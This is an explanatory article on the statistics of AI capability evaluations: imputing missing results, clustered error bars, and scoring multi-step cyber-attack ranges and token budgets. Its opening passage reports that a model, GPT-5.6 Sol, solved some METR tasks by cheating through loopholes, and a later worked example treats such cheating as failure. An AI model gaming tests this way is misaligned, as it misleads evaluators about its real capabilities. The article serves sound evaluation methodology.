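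METR still reached a verdict, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. Relying on this evidence is reasonable, but it gives weaker support than a direct measurement would, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a trend can't rule out a sudden jump. For a direct measurement, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, including the runs in which the model didn't cheat.

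### Can a statistical model fill the gap?

Evaluators who can't rerun the missing items, or can't afford to, can impute the results, which means estimating them with a statistical model. For example, in an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 32% on the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive. CAISI notes under the table that it imputed this score "from a subset of samples via IRT" (item response theory).

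IRT stands for item response theory, which researchers developed to analyse human exams. It uses the results of many test-takers on many questions to estimate how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. CAISI uses the simplest version:

success probability = σ(ability − difficulty)

CAISI and METR use the same logistic function. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes a human, while CAISI estimates it from the results of other AI models.

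Suppose a test has five easy challenges with a difficulty of −1 and five hard ones with a difficulty of 1. A new model attempts only the easy ones and solves four, or 80%. Since σ(1.39) is 80%, its ability must be about 1.39 above the easy challenges' difficulty, or about 0.39. Its chance of solving each hard challenge is then σ(0.39 − 1) = σ(−0.61), or about 35%. It would be expected to solve about 1.8 of the five hard challenges, so its imputed score is (4 + 1.8) ÷ 10 = 58%.

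Dropping the five missing challenges would give 80%, which is too high if the missing ones are harder. The worst-case bounds are 40% to 90%. Imputation uses other models' results to estimate how hard the missing challenges are, so it can correct an error that dropping them would leave in place.

The formula's accuracy depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single number describes the model's ability, so that items that are hard for other models are equally hard for this one. This fails if a model is good at breaking codes but poor at working out how a program functions. The second is that, after accounting for ability and difficulty, the reason an item is missing is unrelated to whether the model would have solved it. This is plausible if CAISI ran a random subset to save money, but less plausible if the model refused the rest. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused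 cyber tasks.

Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests partly to discover whether a model can do something its other results would not predict. Imputation can't reveal such a capability because it predicts the missing result from those other results.

CAISI's report omits much of what a reader would need to judge the 32%, including how many challenges the model attempted, how CAISI chose them, and why the others had no result. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had attempted 100 challenges and solved 32, for example, the worst-case bounds on its success rate across all 285 would be 11% to 76%, and the estimate would depend mostly on the statistical model. With 250 attempts and 80 successes, the bounds would be 28% to 40%.

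The imputed score also has no error bar. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 repeated the figure without a standard error, though it gave standard errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points for the other models' scores on the same challenges. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, about 7 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro's imputed score. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had attempted all 285 challenges, its standard error would have been about 2.8 points, and the gap would have been about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference. If it had attempted 100, and the statistical model added no information, its standard error would have been about 4.7 points, and the gap would have been 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. This benchmark alone would not clearly separate the two models in either case.

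CAISI handled another gap in the May report differently. It left a blank for GPT-5.4 mini's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, after technical problems affected the run. A blank is less convenient than an estimate, but readers won't mistake it for a measurement. An evaluator who does impute a score can report the result on the attempted items and the number of attempts beside it.

### Resolving four of the ten items

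Suppose the evaluator of the invented test merges the helpful-only results, then finds that technical faults caused four of the ten unresolved items. In each case, a server lost the model's answer before anyone graded it. She reruns each of the four once with the original settings and gets three correct answers and one wrong one.

| | Before the reruns | After the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 62 |
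| Wrong | 31 | 32 |
| Unresolved | 10 | 6 |
| Worst-case bounds | 59% to 69% | 62% to 68% |

The whole range is now above the 60% threshold, so no decision about the other six items can bring the score below it. Suppose three of them have disputed grades and three were solved by cheating. If the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, as METR does, and leaves the disputes open, the range is 62% to 65%. If she drops all six items, the score is 62 ÷ 94 = 66%. She should still report how many items of each kind remain.

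If all four reruns had failed, the range would have been 59% to 65%, and the verdict would have depended on the disputed grades and the cheating.

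## How many independent tests are there when items are related?

The invented test now has 62 correct answers, 32 wrong ones and 6 unresolved items. If the evaluator counts the unresolved items as failures, the model scores 62%. To judge how much of that score is luck, evaluators usually compute its standard error, the typical gap between the measured score and the score over all items of the same kind:

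standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.62 and n = 100, the standard error is 4.9 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or 9.5 points in either direction. The standard error formula assumes the 100 items are independent, but they come from only 10 scenarios with 10 items each.

### How do items become dependent?

Items are dependent when they share something that makes them all easier or harder, such as a scenario, document, piece of software, skill or earlier step in a long task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the examples of reading tests with several questions on each passage and MGSM, a mathematics test with the same questions in many languages.

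Repeated runs of one item are also dependent. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 100 items five times and the five runs of an item always agree. The 500 results then contain no more information than one run of each item, but the formula with n = 500 gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.9. Miller recommends averaging each item's runs and computing the standard error from the 100 averages.

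Extra runs do improve precision when a model's answers vary from run to run, because they average out that variation. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, a second run of every item reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

Prompts in a red-teaming session can be extremely dependent on one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply. Kaur counts this as one trial, because a second independent trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed.

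The usual standard error is too small for dependent items because chance differences in difficulty don't cancel out as well. With 100 unrelated items, a few unexpectedly hard ones tend to balance a few unexpectedly easy ones. If the 100 items come from ten scenarios with ten items each, one unexpectedly hard scenario can make the model fail ten items at once.

### The design effect

The design effect measures how much dependence increases the variance of a score. Here m is the number of items in each cluster (no longer the number of missing items), ρ is the correlation between two items in the same cluster, and σ² is the variance of each item's result.

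The number of correct answers in one cluster is the sum of m results. Its variance includes the m individual variances, and also a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items:

variance of a cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The test has n ÷ m clusters. If they are independent of each other, their variances add up to nσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The score is the total divided by n, so its variance is this sum divided by n²:

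variance of the score = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent items, and the second is the design effect. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3 in the invented test, the model has a 73% chance of solving an item when it has solved another in the same scenario, but only a 43% chance when it has failed the other. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 items give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √3.7, from 9.5 to about 18 points.

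The margin of 18 points is still slightly too small, because ten clusters are too few for the multiplier of 1.96 to be accurate. A common correction is to use the multiplier from the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom (one less than the number of clusters). That multiplier is 2.26, which makes the margin about 21 points.

Writing more items for the same ten scenarios would hardly help. With 20 items per scenario, the 200 items would be equivalent to 30 independent ones, and however many items were added, the effective number could not exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33. Adding ten new scenarios with ten items each would raise the effective number to 54.

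### Miller's clustered standard error

An evaluator with results from several clusters can estimate the effect of dependence directly, without assuming a value for ρ. Miller adapts a method from the social sciences, which starts from the usual squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster. The term is positive when both items score above the average or both score below it. With one equally weighted result per item, the formula simplifies to

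clustered standard error = √(sum of D² over all clusters) ÷ n

where D is the number of correct answers in a cluster minus the number expected from the overall score.

Suppose the ten scenarios in the invented test have 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3 and 1 correct answers. At an overall score of 62%, the expected number correct in each scenario is 6.2, so D is 3.8 for the two best scenarios and −5.2 for the worst one. The squares of the ten differences add up to 87.6, and √87.6 ÷ 100 is 9.4 points. The 95% margin is then about 18 points, the same as the design effect gives when ρ = 0.3.

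Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on three tests, using results from Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

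RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, compared with about 16 in DROP, so clustering makes little difference to RACE-H. MGSM has clusters of ten, like the invented test, and its ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. A ρ of 0.3 is therefore a plausible assumption for closely related items, although ρ is much higher in some tests and much lower in others.

### How large is the correlation in practice?

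Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when the same number of items comes from fewer sources. One of the tests was GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. With only 10 templates, a 10-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

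The correlation can be close to one or almost zero:

| Test | What the items share | Typical cluster size | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagnosticIQ* | A rule for maintaining industrial equipment | 45 | 0.90 | About 40 |
| GSM-Symbolic | A problem template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | A software repository | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | An academic subject | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 |

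*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models and found that its questions were equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. When it compared leading models rule by rule, none of the four closest pairs differed significantly. The GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench design effects apply to samples with the cluster sizes in the table. SWE-bench tasks from the same repository share little beyond the code base, and Qiu found that much of their small correlation came from differences in difficulty.

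The MMLU-Pro figures come from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) and are medians over nine pairs of models, calculated for the difference in score between the two models in each pair. The correlation is tiny, but it still nearly doubles the variance because each subject has hundreds of questions, so an evaluator can't ignore a small ρ when the clusters are large. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5 because a few subjects accounted for most of the difference between the two models.

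Results from earlier models can help an evaluator choose a value for ρ. On SWE-bench, Qiu used the results of other systems to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary, and three earlier systems worked nearly as well as ten. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems, so an evaluator should estimate it again once the new model's results are available.

### Should every item or every scenario count equally?

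Dependence can affect the score itself when clusters differ in size. Suppose a model solves 90% of the 40 items in one scenario and 30% of the 10 items in each of six others. Its score is (36 + 18) ÷ 100 = 54% if every item counts equally, but (90% + 6 × 30%) ÷ 7 ≈ 39% if every scenario counts equally.

The first average estimates success on an item picked at random from the test, and the second estimates average success in a scenario picked at random. Weighting by item makes sense if the large scenario has more items because that situation is more common in real attacks. If it has more items only because they were easy to write, weighting by scenario is better. METR's time-horizon calculation similarly gives tasks from large families less weight. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, because the choice changes the score by 15 points in this example.

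Weighting by scenario can also make the score more precise. When clusters differ in size, m in the design effect should be the average cluster size, weighted by each cluster's number of items. Here that average is 22, since 40 items are in a cluster of 40 and 60 are in clusters of 10. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 7.3, so the 100 items carry as much information as about 14 independent ones. Averaging by scenario raises this to about 19, because the score then depends less on the large scenario.

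How an evaluator samples clusters can also shift the score. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiment, large and small repositories had the same chance of selection. The average score was 3 to 4 points lower than on the full benchmark, where large repositories contribute more tasks.

### Success within several tries

Dependence between runs of the same item also matters when an evaluator reports the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k tries. If some items are harder than others, pooling the runs of all items before computing this chance gives the wrong answer.

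Suppose the model solves each item in one half of a test on 80% of tries and never solves the items in the other half. Its chance of solving an item at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.2⁵, or almost 100%, in the first half and zero in the second, so it solves about 50% of all items within five tries. An evaluator who treats all runs as equivalent would use the average success rate of 40% and compute 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% instead.

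Pooling overstates this rate whenever success rates differ between items, and never understates it. It treats every failure as chance, as if another attempt might succeed, although the model may be unable to solve the item at all. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this could make an attacker's repeated attempts look much more useful than they are.

The remedy is to compute the chance for each item separately and then average over items. If the model succeeded on c of an item's N runs, the chance that k runs chosen at random from those N include a success is

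1 − (number of ways to choose k failures) ÷ (number of ways to choose any k runs)

For example, an item with 3 successes in 10 runs has 252 possible sets of five runs, and 21 of those sets contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five runs is therefore 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or about 92%. The method needs at least k runs of every item.

Error bars for these rates are less reliable than for ordinary scores. Qiu widened the usual 95% interval by the square root of the design effect, which worked well for single tries. But the widened interval contained the true score only 76% of the time for success within 16 tries when the problems came from just 10 templates. Qiu recommends labelling such intervals uncalibrated.

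### What does a score of zero show?

A model that solves none of the items may still have some ability. The 95% upper limit is the highest success rate at which a score of zero would still have a 5% chance of happening. For n independent items it is the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, p is approximately 3 ÷ n. With 40 independent items, the limit is about 7.5%, or 7.2% if calculated exactly. Solving none of 40 tasks therefore does not show that the model's success rate is below 5%.

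Dependence raises the limit. If the 40 items are worth only 10 independent ones, the exact formula gives about 26%. The evaluator can't tell from the results which figure is right, because when every item scores zero, scores don't vary within or between scenarios, and this can happen with any ρ. Miller's clustered standard error doesn't help either, because it is also zero when all the scores are the same. The evaluator therefore has to assume a value for ρ, preferably based on earlier models or similar tests, and state it alongside the limit.

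Using the effective number in the exact formula is only an approximation. Kaur warns that the design effect describes variance, while the exact formula expects a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own success rate and uses ρ to set how much those rates vary. The following limits are for 40 items in four scenarios of ten:

| Assumed ρ | Effective number of items | Limit from the effective number | Limit from the beta-binomial model |
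|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 13% | 10% |
| 0.33 | 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% | 53% |

The approximation is too high for the two middle values. An effective number of 10 can also come from ten scenarios with four items each, where the items in a scenario always succeed or fail together. The limit is then exactly 26%, because the test contains ten independent trials. The effective number alone doesn't determine the limit, so a reader also needs the number and size of the clusters.

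### Which methods work with few clusters?

Miller's clustered standard error is easy to compute, but it needs many clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite about 50 as a standard minimum. They note that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. If the 62 correct answers in the invented test happened to be spread almost evenly, with six or seven in each scenario, the clustered standard error would be only 1.3 points, smaller than the usual standard error of 4.9. With a single scenario it would always be zero, because the overall score is that scenario's score.

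Resampling whole clusters (a cluster bootstrap) has a similar weakness, because it can't measure how the model would do in scenarios unlike those in the test. The evaluator draws ten scenarios at random from the test's ten, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The method works even for scores that have no simple error formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for it, which can also treat the repeated runs of an item as a cluster.

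Qiu checked how often 95% intervals contained the true score on GSM-Symbolic:

| How the 100 problems were drawn | Usual interval | Interval from resampling templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, resampling gives a much better interval than the usual method, but the interval is still too narrow. Widening the usual interval with a correlation (ρ) estimated from other questions raised coverage to 93%. Evaluators with few scenarios can therefore get a better interval by estimating ρ from similar items outside the test, if they have results on such items.

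Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, instead analyse small tests with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assume that the AI model has an overall success rate θ and that its success rate on each cluster varies around θ. A number d controls this variation, with ρ = 1 ÷ (d + 1). The analysis starts from broad assumptions about θ and d, called priors, and uses the test results to work out which values are plausible.

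The statistical model also moves each cluster's estimated rate towards the overall rate, most strongly for clusters with few items. For example, if θ is 62% and ρ is 0.3, an AI model that solves both items in a two-item scenario has an estimated rate of 80% there, not 100%. If it solves all ten items in a ten-item scenario, the estimate is 93%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results with between 3 and 100 items. Even with 100 independent items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With clustered items, both the usual and the clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only the Bayesian model for clustered data was accurate at every size. The comparison favours that model because the data were simulated from the same kind of model. When the priors did not match the data, the Bayesian intervals were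 generally no worse than the usual ones.

UK AISI has published its own software for models of this kind, *HiBayES*. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed it for results with several levels, such as runs within items and items within subjects, and recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which matters for costly agent tasks. The evaluator has to choose the priors and check that the computation has worked. With ten scenarios, the results contain little information about ρ, so the prior can noticeably affect the interval, and an evaluator should try more than one prior.

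### Does the score describe these items or a wider set?

Whether an evaluator should correct for clustering depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is the model's success rate on the exact items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is its success rate on all potential items that resemble them.

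Benchmark accuracy is defined on a fixed set of items, so its only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. If the model always solves the same 62 items in the invented test and never solves the other 38, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 62%. If it has a 62% chance of solving each item, a single run of the test has a margin of 9.5 points. The evaluator needs repeated runs to tell these cases apart. Correlation between items in a scenario doesn't matter here if the runs are independent.

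NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows that the usual standard error makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. In its example, a group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. Their results on the table problems were more consistent across runs of the same question than on the logic problems, but varied more between questions.

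For generalized accuracy, the items are a sample, and the usual standard error is valid if they are independent. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, Keller and colleagues also fit a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the tested model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much like item response theory. The mixed model gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals, and it required more assumptions about the data. An evaluator can add an effect for each scenario to such a model. Without these effects, the mixed model could treat ten related items as ten separate pieces of evidence, which would make its narrower interval misleading.

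Even for generalized accuracy, correlation between items does not by itself justify a correction for clustering. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision depends on how the researcher drew the sample. When nobody has assigned treatments to whole clusters, the correction is justified if the sample leaves out some of the clusters that the conclusion is meant to cover. In a simulation where a random sample included all 100 clusters, the ordinary standard error of 0.004 was correct, while the clustered one was 0.100.

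Qiu found the same with real results from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When each sample drew its problems from only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 58% of the time. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the interval contained the true score 99% of the time. The problems within a combination were just as similar as before, but the mix no longer varied by chance.

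Many tests fall between these cases, because they cover a large share of a limited number of clusters. If a test covers t of the T scenarios that exist, the part of the variance that comes from choosing scenarios shrinks by a factor of 1 − t ÷ T. In the invented test, with ρ = 0.3 and items drawn at random within each scenario, the margins are:

| Scenarios that the score should represent | 95% margin |
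|---|---|
| Only the 10 in the test | 8 points |
| 20, including the 10 in the test | 14 points |
| A very large number | 18 points |

The evaluator has to justify the choice of row by the threat being tested for, because the results alone can't determine it. Anthropic's test of designing DNA fragments covers ten pathogens, and the first row applies if those are the only pathogens of concern. But in a test of hacking skill with ten practice networks, the networks represent the many that an attacker might target, so the third row applies. Correcting for having only ten clusters brings the margin for that row to about 21 points.

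## How should an attack made of many steps be scored?

Dependence is strongest when a model has to pass one step before it can attempt the next. Suppose an agent must find a French recipe in a folder, translate it and convert the quantities. If it never finds the recipe, the evaluator learns nothing about its French. The last two steps count as "not reached", rather than failed or refused, because the agent never tried them.

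If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can do the whole job, a step the agent did not reach counts against it, because the job isn't done. If she wants to know how good the agent is at translation, a translation step it did not reach is a missing result.

The items in the invented test are separate questions, but suppose the ten in its worst scenario were successive steps of one attack, and the model passed the first and failed the second. Eight of the 32 wrong answers would then be steps the model never reached. As a measure of skill at each step, the test would have 62 correct answers, 24 wrong and 14 missing, and its upper bound would rise from 68% to 76%.

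This problem affected a UK AISI test in April 2026. Its "Cooling Tower" range (a simulated network for practising attacks) focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI therefore cautioned that the result did not necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial systems. By May a newer version of the model had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

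### Average progress and completed attacks

"The Last Ones", another UK AISI range, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, a deliberate route for the attacker, and no active defenders. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

In July 2026, NIST published results for Kimi K3 and compared them with those of other models. The table adds two of AISI's results from April:

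| Model | Average steps | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

The average shows how far a typical attempt gets, and the completion rate shows how often the model carries out the whole attack, but neither determines the other. A model that stops after step 17 every time averages 17 steps, and so does a model that completes all 32 steps in half its attempts and stops after step 2 in the rest. The second model is much more dangerous when acting on its own. Kimi K3's average includes one attempt that completed all 32 steps, so its other nine attempts averaged about 15.

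Counting completed attacks is better if the danger threshold concerns an attack without human help. The average number of steps completed is more informative about weaker models, since it can show improvement before any of them finishes the attack. This average is also relevant if a skilled person could take over where the model gets stuck. However, it gives every step the same weight, and some steps may be far harder than others.

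Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the completion rate. If one of the ten succeeds, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.3% to 44.5%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Across the whole interval, that chance ranges from under 3% to almost 100%.

The interval for 7 completions in 10 attempts is 35% to 93%. Two equally capable models would differ by as much as Kimi K3, with 1 completion, and the best model, with 7, only about 2% of the time, so Kimi K3 is very probably weaker. The difference between 6 and 7 completions is no evidence that one model is more capable. Even the rise from 3 completions to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance, though the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Small counts are also sensitive to a single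 attempt. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5, and AISI's May post reports 3.

The Last Ones counts as one item with ten runs, however many steps it has, so these intervals apply only to attempts on this network.

### Why are the steps not 32 separate items?

Only Kimi K3's ten attempts are independent, not the steps within them. If an evaluator treated the steps as 320 independent results, of which about 170, or 53%, are successes, the usual formula would give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, or less than one step. A model that finished five attempts and stopped after step 2 in the other five would also have 170 successes, but the standard error of its average would be 5 steps, or about 16 points.

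Treating the steps as separate items also hides how quickly small failure rates add up. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 is

0.95³² = 19%

It would pass only about 15 steps on average, because each failure ends the attempt.

Suppose another model always passes 31 of the steps when tested on them separately, but can never pass step 12. Its average success rate per step is 97%, which is higher than 95%, but every attempt at the full attack fails at step 12. An evaluator therefore can't use the average success rate per step to work out how often a model will complete the attack.

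GLM-5.2's results look more like those of the model with one hard step. UK AISI found that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. UK AISI adds that such results can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for that step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the second problem as common, with models doing well on individual tasks but failing when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

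An evaluator can investigate a stall by starting new attempts just before the hard step, with the earlier steps already done. If the model passes, the length of the attack probably caused the stall. The evaluator should report these attempts separately, because a prepared start may be tidier than the situation the model would have created, or may lack information it would have collected during the earlier steps.

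### Success among the attempts that reached a step

A more useful report gives two figures for every step: the share of attempts that reached it, and the success rate among those attempts. Here is an invented attack with three stages and 100 attempts:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that passed it | Success among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
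| 3 | 50 | 37 | 74% |

The completion rate is 37%, and the table shows that most failures happen at stage 2. The attempts that reach stage 3 are not typical, so stage 3 may not be easier than stage 2, although it looks easier in the table.

Suppose the agent makes good notes during stage 1 in half of its 100 attempts. With good notes, it passes stage 2 90% of the time and stage 3 80% of the time. Without them, the rates are 10% and 20%. Then 50 attempts reach stage 3, 45 with good notes and 5 without. Of these, 36 with good notes and 1 without pass, and 37 out of 50 is the 74% in the table. If all 100 attempts had reached stage 3, only 50 would have passed it, the same number that passed stage 2, so the two stages are equally hard on average.

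The same effect can distort comparisons between models. A weak model may reach a late step only in its few best attempts, and so have a higher success rate on that step than a strong model that nearly always reaches it. Publishing how many attempts reached each step helps readers notice this, since only two or three attempts out of ten may reach a late step.

### Attempts that run out of tokens

If an attempt runs out of its 100 million tokens at step 20, those 20 steps are a lower limit on how far it would have got with more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues call such results "budget-censored lower bounds" in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

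The token budget can determine whether a model appears to have a capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have produced zero completions for every model. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

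A fixed token budget affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a human would need. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. But McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from a much larger budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

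An evaluator can check whether a limit is too low by plotting progress against tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They describe growth below 1 percentage point as weak. If a model averages 16 steps at 50 million tokens and 17 at 100 million, its score rises from 50% to 53.1%. Dividing the 3.1 points by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the result at 100 million is clearly a lower bound.

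On The Last Ones, three of the five models examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high average. AISI had found the April version still improving at the limit, and the change of version may explain the difference. In May, AISI nevertheless expected performance to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens.

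These plots can mislead when the number of attempts changes along the curve. In AISI's April plot, the averages for Opus 4.5 and two other models come from 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 from there to 100 million. The average could jump or fall at 10 million just because the remaining attempts were better or worse than the others. The shaded band around each line runs from the lowest attempt to the highest, so it isn't a confidence interval and would tend to widen with more attempts.

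Attempts that run out of tokens also complicate the success rate at each step. Suppose ten attempts reach step 18: four pass it, three give up and three run out of tokens. The success rate within the token budget is 40%. If the three unfinished attempts had continued with a larger budget, the rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. Dropping them would give 4 ÷ 7 = 57%, but attempts that are going badly probably use more tokens, so the remaining seven are unlikely to be a fair sample.

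### Partial credit on ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit differently. It has 41 separate items, each a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, and scores each one on 16 flags in five tiers. The lowest tier shows that the agent has reached the faulty code, and the highest includes arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run instructions of their choice.

CAISI reports the share of all flags a model captures, which is different from the share of attacks it can carry out. In the joint test with UK AISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 items, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The two lowest tiers contain 5 of the 16 flags, so a model that captured those flags on every item and no others would score 31%.

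Lee and Brumley's own results for Mythos Preview show where its attempts stopped:

| Tier, from lowest to highest | Items that reached it | Share of the items that reached the tier below |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 90% |
| Limited control inside the engine | 35 | 95% |
| Wider control outside it | 21 | 60% |
| Full control | 18 | 86% |

The largest loss is between the third and fourth tiers. Lee and Brumley nevertheless put the model's success at this transition at "essentially 1", because they considered only the 21 items on which it had reached the fourth tier or higher, which guarantees a rate of 100%. The 60% in the table includes the 14 items on which the model stopped at the third tier. The table counts the best of three attempts at each item. On the 18 items with full control, the model typically succeeded in two of the three attempts.

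If the 41 items are independent, the formula for zero successes gives an upper limit of about 7% on Kimi K3's success rate for arbitrary code execution. That limit is reasonable for similar flaws in V8, but all 41 items come from that one program, so they form a single cluster when the result is applied to software in general. The beta-binomial model raises the limit to about 18% if flaws in the same program have a correlation of 0.1, and to about 38% if the correlation is 0.3.

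The zero also depends on which software the evaluator used. GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the items with Lee and Brumley's standard software, but on one with OpenAI's own agent software.

Agents may also give up long before they run out of budget. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns per item. Under the benchmark's original rule, where an attempt ends as soon as the agent stops working, more than 90% of attempts ended before the budget ran out. Making the agents continue raised the average number of flags from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, though the gains were much smaller in later turns. The agents sometimes concluded that a result was impossible and then achieved it later in the same attempt. CAISI's version of the test also prompts agents to continue, which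 should reduce this problem.

### What if the attack has no planned steps?

An attack can be scored by steps only if the route is known. UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate way in, and it has better defences than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in "every completed run", while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

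The word "completed" matters because it sets the denominator of the success rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its attempts, which gives a 95% lower limit of 78% for its success rate on this network. But GPT-6 Astra solved every attempt it finished. If it had finished 8 of 10 attempts, for example, its success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and the unfinished attempts might be the ones going badly.

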